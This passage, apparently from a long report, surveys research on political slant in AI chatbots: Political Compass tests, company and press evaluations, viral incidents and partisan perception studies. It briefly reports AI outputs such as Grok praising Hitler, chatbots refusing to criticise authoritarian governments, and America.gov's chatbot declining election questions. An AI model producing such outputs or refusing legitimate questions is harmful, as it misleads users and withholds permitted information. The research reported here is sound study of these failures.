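Failing to reproduce an output is weaker evidence than reproducing it. The slanted model in the worked example has a 97% chance of giving no offensive answer in 30 tries. Thirty tries are enough to show that an answer is common, but too few to distinguish a model that gives it once in 1,000 tries from one that gives it once in a million.

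Getting the same answer repeatedly is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to other requests. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested this with 200 statements expressing stereotypes and eight models. The answer changed in 6.3% of cases when an identical question was asked three times, and in 10.5% when the question was worded three ways with the same meaning. The study also compared two ways of collecting 200 answers per model. Using a single prompt template gave bias scores that differed from the full-set result by an average of 10.6 percentage points, while drawing answers at random from many templates reduced the error to below 2 points. Using one template also put pairs of models in the wrong order about a fifth of the time, compared with a twentieth for many templates. The study covered stereotypes rather than party politics, but there is no obvious reason why sampling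 should work differently for politics.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) provides similar evidence from a test in which models voted on motions from the Dutch and Norwegian parliaments. Rewording the prompt sometimes flipped a vote, mostly in smaller models, but the models' overall position among the parties stayed the same. This suggests that models have a real, measurable slant even though single answers are unreliable.

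### Tests that force an answer

A large sample does not help much if the questions are strange. Much of the early research on political slant used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, with no neutral option. The quiz places the respondent on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

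*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier papers using this quiz had pushed models into choosing an option. Without such pressure, all ten models tested often gave answers that the quiz could not score, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. In a sample of the unscorable answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides, which most people would consider reasonable for a contested statement. The researchers also tried stronger pressure, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave few or no valid answers, and Meta's Llama 2 models stopped cooperating once the threats began.

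Small changes of wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the quiz's makers placed them in 2020. The exact scores were therefore unreliable, but GPT-3.5 and the other model in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

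Two years later, in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same quiz to eight open models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average. The researchers also found that a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option, scores near the centre once the order of the options is varied. A centrist score can therefore mean either that the model takes centrist positions or that it barely understood the questions. The second explanation seems to fit some of the smallest models better.

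The answer format can change which model looks more biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three small models often swapped places in the ranking when the format changed between closed questions, rating scales and free text. A headline that names the most biased chatbot may therefore depend as much on the format as on the chatbots.

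### What measurements of slant have found

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked the public to judge the slant of AI models' answers. They put 30 questions on contested subjects, such as the death penalty and school vouchers, to 24 models. Then they showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them and judged which way they leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 of these judgments.

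*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average perceived slants for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, so at least part of the lean is easy to change.

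The Washington Post put these questions to newer models in June 2026. A reporter asked each model to answer in no more than 30 words and marked by hand whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It favoured abolishing the electoral college, taxing the wealthy more and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and never gave only the right-leaning side, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. To check whether these results were due to chance, the Post asked every question five times and had another model sort the answers. The shares of left-leaning and right-leaning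 arguments stayed about the same.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room to give context. A 30-word limit makes a model more likely to leave something out. But Gemini fitted both sides into the same space nearly every time, so the limit can't fully explain the other models' results.

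*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition of the idea that a neutral answer is one both sides approve of. It first rules out any answer for which there is an alternative that one side likes more and the other side likes no less. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The first step is necessary because an answer that everybody hated equally would have no gap.

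The researchers took 200 questions on 20 issues from posts on Reddit, some calm and some angry, and collected answers from five models. They recruited 7,434 Americans, each of whom stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it in seven ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers averaged 0.72 approval from the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama also got higher approval from the liberal side, but by smaller margins. Grok's were nearly level, at 0.61 and 0.60. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write deliberately balanced answers, with one paragraph for each side, and these scored 0.69 and 0.68. By this measure, a model can be nearly neutral and still get fairly high approval from both sides, although conservatives liked the balanced answers on abortion much less than answers that took their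 side.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published its own evaluation of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI had GPT-5 grade answers to about 500 questions on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst score among its older models was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

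The second figure is less reassuring than it seems because the total includes every recipe, spreadsheet formula and cover letter that ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 100 were about politics, the estimate would allow for bias in nearly 1% of political responses. A billion responses of all kinds could contain almost 100,000 biased ones for users to find and post.

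Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large-scale test similar to the poem comparison. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as essays for and against the same policy, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether a model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's two models scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66%.

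Hall, whose own work relies on human judges, thinks companies should not grade themselves. He argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that a model may be unable to detect a lean it shares, that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's, and that people will not trust a company's verdict on its own product. As precautions, Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions and repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that the grades are accurate. Claude and GPT-5 also disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the worst score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a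 pair in which one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models carry out writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of request adapted from real users, each in a neutral, positive and negative version, producing 148,302 responses. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. What a model wrote depended mostly on the issue and the task.

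A Danish test in February and March 2026 placed the models it covered at the political centre or to the left of it. But when the researchers asked for voting advice on behalf of invented voters, the chatbots favoured parties from across the spectrum, including the left-wing Red–Green Alliance and the free-market Liberal Alliance, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. Some models never put certain large parties first, which would matter to a voter but would not show up in a left–right score.

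### Why the results disagree

The four comparisons that cover several companies' models do not produce the same ranking.

| Company | Harrison: perceived slant, 2025 | Anthropic: equal help for both sides, 2025 | Stray and colleagues: liberal approval minus conservative approval, 2026 | The Decoder: answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | strongest left lean | 89% | 0.12 | 80% |
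| xAI | second-strongest left lean | 96% | 0.01 | 40% |
| Google | close to neutral | 97% | 0.07 | 7% |
| Anthropic | – | 94–95% | 0.06 | 43% |
| DeepSeek | close to neutral | – | – | 70% |
| Meta | – | 66% | 0.10 | – |

Anthropic and the Post got different results largely because they tested different things. Anthropic measured whether a model will argue for either side when a user asks it to, while the Post measured which arguments a model offers when the user has not taken a side. Grok and Claude could therefore score about 95% on Anthropic's test and still give only left-leaning arguments in two fifths of their answers on the Post's. Anthropic's figures are more relevant to the worry that a chatbot will refuse to help conservatives, and the Post's to the worry that it will nudge undecided users to the left.

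An average can also hide opposite leanings on different issues, because they cancel out. Grok's gap of 0.01 makes it look like the most neutral model in the approval study, but its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. On nearly every issue, another answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

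How a tester reaches the model may matter as much. The Post sent its questions through an API, the connection software developers use, and supplied its own system prompt. Westwood and his colleagues used almost the same prompt, with a longer limit. People who open ChatGPT or talk to Grok on X get the company's instructions instead, which can change the answers considerably, as The New York Times found with Grok. This may be one reason OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the Post's results. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it admits these differences could affect the scores.

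None of these comparisons used a random sample of real political conversations. The compass quiz is the furthest from ordinary use, because it forces a choice that most models otherwise avoid. The Danish test also asked models to take positions on statements written for voters and candidates. The Post asked natural questions but allowed unnaturally short answers. Four in five of OpenAI's written questions are slanted on purpose, and half of those are emotionally charged. The Swedish study and the approval study come closer because they start from text that people really wrote, although nobody wrote the Reddit posts for a chatbot. OpenAI did examine real conversations, but outsiders can't check what it found. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that outsiders can't design a test that reveals the effect on users if they can't see what users ask.

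How a reader should interpret "left" and "right" also depends on the question. The Decoder points out that on some topics in the Post's test, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer could be accurate. This explains few of the results, because the electoral college and the top tax rate are matters of values on which a model could easily present both sides.

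Still, when the tests show an overall lean in the big American models, it is usually to the left. OpenAI's models ranked as the most slanted in three of the four comparisons in the table and second from last in the other. In Sweden, however, ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than its rivals, which is a good reason to doubt that any ranking holds for every language and task.

### Notorious models and measured ones

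If viral outputs were good samples, the models with the worst reputations for partisanship should also do worst in the tests. Gemini is the clearest counterexample. Its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers made it the leading example of "woke" AI in February 2024. But the public rated Google's models the least slanted in 2025, and Gemini was by far the most balanced model in the Post's test a year later.

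Grok had the opposite reputation, because Musk sold it as an alternative to "woke" AI and it became notorious for praising Hitler. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments. When Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey with models released by late summer 2025, around the time of the Hitler posts, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Gab's conservative chatbot, Arya, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's test. OpenAI's models had the strongest measured lean, but OpenAI had no incident in those years as famous as Gemini's or Grok's.

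These comparisons are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem, because Gemini's incident involved pictures of people and the tests measured written answers about policy. Different instructions govern a company's image tool and its text model, so the image tool can overcorrect for race while the text model carefully presents both sides. The tests also came at least a year after the pictures, so they can't show that Brin was wrong when he said in 2024 that Gemini leaned left.

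Gemini was also mocked in 2024 for an answer that had nothing to do with a left-wing lean. Free Systems recounts that when a user asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed that answer. In the Post's test two years later, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory. A model that strongly tends to present both sides earns a high score for balance, but it will sometimes give an answer that horrifies people. The viral answer and the measurements may both accurately describe this habit.

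Grok's viral posts are hard to compare with its test results because the public product and the API ran under different instructions. The posts about Hitler came from the version on X, which was following xAI's instructions, while the Post's reporter used the API and gave Grok his own instructions. His result suggests that the underlying model leans left on many policy questions, even though xAI's instructions can push the public version to the right. On transgender rights, however, Grok gave only the right-leaning side even through the API, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody had intervened on that topic, which is plausible, but a single topic is weak evidence.

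The best-known incidents also fit the worked example badly, because their outputs were common at the time and did not take ten million tries to produce. Many users got Gemini to draw the same kinds of false pictures, Grok brought up "white genocide" with people who had asked about baseball, and ChatGPT repeatedly refused to write the Trump poem. It was wrong to dismiss these outputs as one-in-a-million flukes. The sampling argument applies to them only in a weaker form, because an output can be typical of one request or one day and still be a poor guide to the model's other outputs.

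### Rare failures and changed models

Critics of judging a model by its average output reply that some failures matter however rare they are. A model that gives balanced arguments on tax policy but praises Hitler once in a million replies would pass every test of slant described above. If a billion people each asked it one question, it would praise Hitler about 1,000 times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests before release tend to miss such failures. Companies typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while the public sends billions a day. Each request has its own small chance of getting a bad answer, so with enough requests, at least one bad answer becomes nearly certain. The paper's examples include instructions for making dangerous chemicals, where a single failure can do serious harm.

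A genuine screenshot proves that a model can produce a certain answer, but that doesn't show which way the model leans. For chemical weapons, or for abuse aimed at a particular person, knowing that the model can produce the answer may be enough. Reporters and users who look for rare failures therefore provide useful information that a model's average behavior can't, provided that they describe what they found as a failure and not as the model's typical opinion.

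An average can also miss a pattern that is common but not partisan. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that, in the Oversight Board's tests, models were much more likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict criticism, such as those of Thailand or Saudi Arabia, than governments that allow it. These refusals favour authoritarian governments of every kind, so a left-right score would not detect them. Someone who posted a screenshot of one refusal would have revealed a real and repeatable bias that most measurements of slant had not tested for.

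Viral incidents and careful measurements can both go out of date. By May 2023, people who still cited the poem refusal were describing a model that had changed. Not every chatbot changes quickly, however. When Brookings tested seven in late 2025, it found that only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington. A careful measurement can go out of date as soon as the company changes the system prompt, and it can miss an incident entirely. The old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler were active for 16 hours, so a test that ended the day before would have found nothing unusual.

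## The view that party loyalty matters more than the output

Most people never see a measurement of a model's slant, only screenshots, usually shared by someone with an opinion about them. People who think party loyalty matters most build on this. They argue that a politician or news outlet picks one answer out of millions and tells followers what it means. The followers mostly accept that interpretation because they trust the source and already like or dislike the chatbot's owner.

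Democrats' complaints about AI companies fit this account well. Brookings lists some of the events that alarmed liberals in 2025. Apple's chief executive gave Donald Trump a plaque on a 24-karat gold base, Amazon announced a $40 million licensing fee for a documentary about Melania Trump, and Mark Zuckerberg apologised for "too much censorship" at Meta. None of these events involved a chatbot's output, and when Brookings looked for a similar shift to the right in the chatbots, it found one only in Grok. Liberals may have been right to worry about what the companies would do next, but their suspicion of the other chatbots came from the owners' behaviour.

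### The hostile media effect

Psychologists documented a similar pattern long before chatbots existed. In September 1982, just after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the city's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and asked them how fair it was. Sixty-eight of the students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

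Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same six news segments and rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students gave it 6.7, so each group thought it favoured the other side. Researchers now call this the hostile media effect.

The two groups' ratings differed partly because they had different standards. Someone who is sure one side deserves nearly all the blame will find an even-handed report unfair, because it treats that side too kindly. The groups also noticed or remembered different content. Pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the shares at 16% and 57%. Their ratings still differed after Vallone and colleagues statistically controlled for these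 impressions, so both explanations seem to be needed.

Students on each side also inferred that the news editors personally disagreed with them. Critics of AI companies make the same inference when they read a company's values into a picture or a poem. Within both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves best informed saw the most bias. Knowing a lot about an issue gives people more ideas about what a fair report should include.

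The effect does not always appear. In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 presidential election, 66% thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed articles about the campaign to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of these people had strong feelings about either man, and the campaign was over.

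Complaints from both parties don't prove that an AI model is neutral, just as complaints from both sides didn't prove that the news coverage that Vallone and colleagues studied was fair. The study had no objective measure of fairness, and the neutral students' average rating of 3.8 was closer to the pro-Israeli students' average than to the pro-Arab students', although the better-informed neutral students fell about midway.

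### When a machine is the source

People may not expect a machine to take sides, and in 2022 this seems to have made AI appear less biased. In two online experiments that autumn, 1,197 Americans read the same article, with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI called JAMIE or both. Readers saw less bias in the article when they believed the AI had written it alone. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. When the human journalist shared the byline, this reduction in perceived bias disappeared on average.

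The people who saw less bias under the AI byline were those who disliked AI or had moderate views of it. Those who liked AI saw about as much bias under either byline, possibly because only the sceptics were surprised by a competent article. But JAMIE was fictional, with no famous founder and no history of political answers. ChatGPT now has both, so the 2022 results may not apply to it.

### An accusation without a new output

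In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot favours the other party. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, they surveyed 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for US citizens.

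Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, over three rounds of messages. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, without any mention of a direction.
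- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data could tilt it towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.
- The last group read the same party warning, plus some facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party, and they saw him with Trump.

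Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the shorter party warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%), and the longer one 28% less persuasive (16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning.

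The warning that mentioned bias without naming a party made no detectable difference, but a suggestion that the bias favoured their opponents did put people off. This is good evidence for the loyalty view.

The party warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Both warnings raised that suspicion in both parties, and with either warning, the gap between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Strong partisans did not react significantly more than weak ones, and neither did people who especially disliked the other party. This fits the loyalty view less well, because one would expect the most loyal people to react most if loyalty drives the effect, although comparisons between subgroups are less precise than the main result.

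The transcripts suggest that the warnings worked by leading people to treat the conversation as a dispute with an opponent. People who had read the longer warning wrote more than the control group and argued more with the chatbot, based on an AI model's pairwise comparisons of the conversations. They showed little sign of losing interest or simply dismissing what it told them. Afterwards they were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and they trusted chatbots in general slightly less.

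Everyone talked to the same model, which had the same instructions each time, so ChatGPT became less persuasive because of what people had read beforehand, not because of anything new it had done. A politician could presumably do similar damage to a chatbot's credibility without finding a bad answer or saying anything false, since the researchers used only real facts and photographs of Altman to give the two parties opposite impressions of him.

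The experiment is limited as evidence about incidents. Participants had one short conversation with one model, and ChatGPT kept most of its persuasiveness even after the longer warning. It can also be sensible to trust a source less after learning that it is slanted. None of the participants saw a viral output, so the results are more direct evidence of how an accusation affects people than of how they interpret a screenshot.

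### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers questions using official government sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, two models with opposite political reputations. The chatbot soon contradicted the president in its answers to several questions from the Associated Press, as Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. It said that federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result, that nobody may be elected president more than twice, and that recent global warming was largely due to human emissions. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name that Trump had tried to replace with "Department of War".

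Trump's opponents were delighted by the chatbot's answers. The media outlet MeidasTouch posted a screenshot in which it called him a "former President" and confirmed that he had been criminally indicted. Raw Story's *Trump's 'woke' government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) quotes several critics, including the political strategist Keith Edwards, who wrote "America.gov is woke" to mock Trump. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, shared the chatbot's answer that Biden had won in 2020 and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

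The answer Schiff shared was correct and unremarkable, and few people would have shared it if it had come from ChatGPT. It became news because the chatbot belonged to Trump's government. Grok may have helped write the chatbot's answers, but liberals who would normally distrust Grok were celebrating them.

A similar story had appeared a year earlier, when Newstalk ZB reported that Truth Search, the AI tool on Trump's social network Truth Social, disputed some of his claims. In Brookings' test, Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets but still came out on the liberal side of both political quizzes, which readers would not have expected from its owner or its sources.

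Weissert reports that while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the America.gov chatbot began replying that it could not answer "political questions". It gave this reply when asked who won in 2020, whether Trump had been impeached and whether he had been convicted of felonies. The report's headline blamed the White House. The next morning, Legum (2026) wrote in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot "was censored".

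The evidence from that day was more mixed. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer the question at about 9:15 a.m. on 30 September, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Changing the wording sometimes changed the response. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. The Straits Times noted that the chatbot also continued to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

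David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz there could be harmless reasons for this. A question about the 2020 election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so it answers sometimes and not others by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that it could be chance but thought the site's guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

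The refusals began within hours of the first embarrassing screenshots, so chance alone explains the timing poorly. The chatbot's statement that it does not provide "political commentary" sounds like a rule somebody wrote, but a website for government services might have such a rule for ordinary reasons. If somebody was trying to hide the 2020 result, the attempt failed within about a day. Legum's explanation may still be right, but he published it before most of this evidence existed, and readers who already expected Trump to censor a chatbot had little reason to wait for the rest.

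### Organised collections of examples

Many people went looking for awkward answers on America.gov at the same time. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the media for liberal bias, regularly questions chatbots in the same way. It publishes the answers it considers slanted, and sympathetic outlets report them.

In June 2026, Fox News reported two of the group's examples, both from January. In one, ChatGPT insisted that nobody named Charlie Kirk had ever been assassinated. In the other, Claude rejected the idea that AI companies should build the First Amendment directly into their policies. MRC president David Bozell concluded that chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral and cannot be trusted". Fox News did not report how many questions the researchers had asked to find these answers.

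The Kirk example is weak evidence of political bias. Kirk, a conservative activist, was killed in September 2025, and a model trained on older text would have no information about his death unless it searched the web. It would presumably make the same mistake about a Democrat killed that month. The answer was badly wrong and would understandably upset Kirk's admirers, which makes it a very effective example for a campaign.

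Fox News also ran its own test. It asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and reported that they "largely ignored" a controversy over his old Reddit posts. But ChatGPT's answer described the posts as "back at the center of the campaign", Gemini's mentioned scrutiny of his "past online footprint", and Claude's cited an earlier Fox News story about one of the posts. Fox News wanted the answers to describe the most offensive posts in full and include its own recent reporting. A Platner supporter might have complained that the posts came up at all. As with the students in 1982, readers' verdicts depend heavily on what they think a fair answer would have contained.

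Some of the group's arguments don't rely on outputs. MRC Free Speech America (2025) responded to OpenAI's study of political bias by pointing out that the company had signed far more contracts with left-leaning media outlets than with right-leaning ones. It called this a clear sign that ChatGPT "is biased at its core". DiGiuseppe and Robison showed Republicans a very similar message about training data, so their experiment gives a rough idea of how such an argument can affect people who accept it. The left has an equivalent in "QuitGPT", a movement that DiGiuseppe and Robison trace to political donations by AI companies and their executives.

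MRC's campaign is partisan, but most measurements find that the big American models lean left, so its general conclusion has better support than some of its examples do. Readers can't tell from the campaign how common slanted answers are, because MRC has no reason to publish the balanced ones its researchers come across.

It is also unclear how many people these campaigns have persuaded. MRC Free Speech America (2026) complained that users "do not recognize the slant" in chatbots' answers, citing interviews in which people generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If most users do not yet associate chatbots with a party, party loyalty can't explain how they interpret every answer. It may matter mainly for people who follow politics closely, who are also the most likely to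 share screenshots.

### Where the parties agree

In the survey of perceived slant that Harrison describes, Democrats and Republicans both thought chatbots leaned left, though they differed on how much. The hostile media effect predicts that each party would see a lean toward the other side. The survey hid the models' names, and people rated Grok among the most left-leaning despite Musk's reputation. People seem to rely more on the text when they can't see the owner's name, which suggests that some of the disagreement over famous incidents is about the owners.

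Party loyalty also poorly explains why nearly everyone condemns certain outputs. xAI did not defend Grok's praise of Hitler, and Google did not defend Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers.

Someone who holds the loyalty view could reply that supporters had no position to adopt because no leader defended these outputs. That may be true, but the most likely reason for the leaders' silence is that the outputs were indefensible. The American parties hold opposing positions on gun regulation and abortion, but not on praise for Hitler. Vallone and colleagues needed an issue with two committed sides to produce their effect, and these outputs did not provide one.

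Politics again affected arguments about whether Google had intended the pictures its AI made and whether Musk was to blame for Grok's posts. People who agreed that an output was terrible could still disagree completely about what it revealed, and the screenshot could not resolve their disagreement.

An experiment could separate the influence of a model's owner from that of its output by showing people the same viral output under different companies' names. If the loyalty view is right, changing the name should alter people's judgments at least as much as changing the output. That seems quite possible for a refusal to write a poem about Trump, but very unlikely for a post praising Hitler.

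## Why one vivid example can outweigh statistics

The argument over viral outputs matters only if a single output can change what people believe about a whole model. It might not, because someone who sees Gemini's picture of a Black Nazi soldier could conclude only that Gemini drew one absurd picture.

Media researchers have studied how vivid examples can outweigh statistics for more than thirty years, mostly with news reports. Journalists often illustrate a problem with a few cases, which researchers call exemplars. A base rate is a figure for how common the problem is, such as the share of carjackings in which someone dies. Readers who get both should judge how common the problem is from the base rate, because a journalist can find a shocking case of almost anything.

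### The carjacking experiment

Gibson and Zillmann (1994), in *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports*, tested this with a magazine-style article about carjacking. They varied how distorted the article's examples were, using four degrees from minimal to extreme. In the extreme version, the carjackers killed their victims. The article gave either precise or vague base rates. Some readers answered questions right after reading and others after a delay.

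Readers of the extreme version considered carjacking a more serious national problem than readers of any of the other three did, and they grossly overestimated how often carjackers kill. Precise figures did not weaken the effect on how serious the problem seemed, and that effect lasted through the delay. The extreme version upset people more, but they rated it no less accurate than the others, so they apparently didn't notice that its cases were unusual.

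Zillmann (2020), in *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, explains such results by how memory works. A concrete incident grabs attention, and people remember it with little thought, especially if it stirs their emotions. When they later judge the danger, the incident comes to mind more easily than abstract information, which is usually more reliable. Zillmann expects the incident's relative influence to grow with time. The carjacking experiment supports only part of this, because the effect lasted but did not grow.

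Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that individual examples, or exemplars, have a real but modest effect. One combined 26 results from 5,480 participants and found that messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages with base rates or without exemplars. The average effect size was 0.26, conventionally small to moderate, so responses to the two kinds of message must have overlapped a great deal. Another meta-analysis found the clearest effects on judgments about the world, such as how common something is or what the public thinks. Perceived bias is largely a judgment of this kind. But these effects were less robust after the analysis accounted for measurements that depended on one another.

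Statistics can matter too. *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) reports an experiment where the exemplars stayed the same while the statistics beside them agreed with them, contradicted them or were missing. The statistics substantially affected people's judgments. In 19 early comparisons of anecdotes and statistics, anecdotes were more persuasive in 13 and statistics in two, with no significant difference in the other four. But the anecdotes were often longer, clearer and more vivid, which gave them an unfair advantage. In a later experiment, 324 people read a newspaper article arguing that a new cultural centre would make a profit, and statistics were more convincing than a single case.

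The 1994 and 2000 experiments may be compatible, because Gibson and Zillmann compared precise figures with vague ones, whereas the later experiment included figures that contradicted the cases. Making a figure more precise may have little effect, but people may reconsider when a figure plainly contradicts the example.

People who see a viral screenshot usually get no statistics with it. OpenAI's estimate of how often ChatGPT's responses are biased, for example, came more than two years after the Trump poem.

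### What spreads before anyone reads it

Readers can judge only from the cases they see. On social media, those are mostly cases that other people chose to share, and several large studies have examined what people share.

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that appeared on both their list of moral words and their list of emotional words, such as "hate", went with about 20% more retweets on average. In tweets about gun control and climate change, these words increased sharing more among people on the tweet author's side of politics than among people on the other side. Tweets about same-sex marriage were mostly favourable at the time, and in those tweets positive moral-emotional words went with more retweets while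 negative ones went with fewer.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this pattern with the original data but found it in only two of six other sets of tweets. When they added the original study's controls, such as the tweet author's number of followers, it remained in one. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In four of the six sets, tweets with more of these letters were shared more. A large collection of tweets can easily contain meaningless correlations like this one that pass the usual statistical tests.

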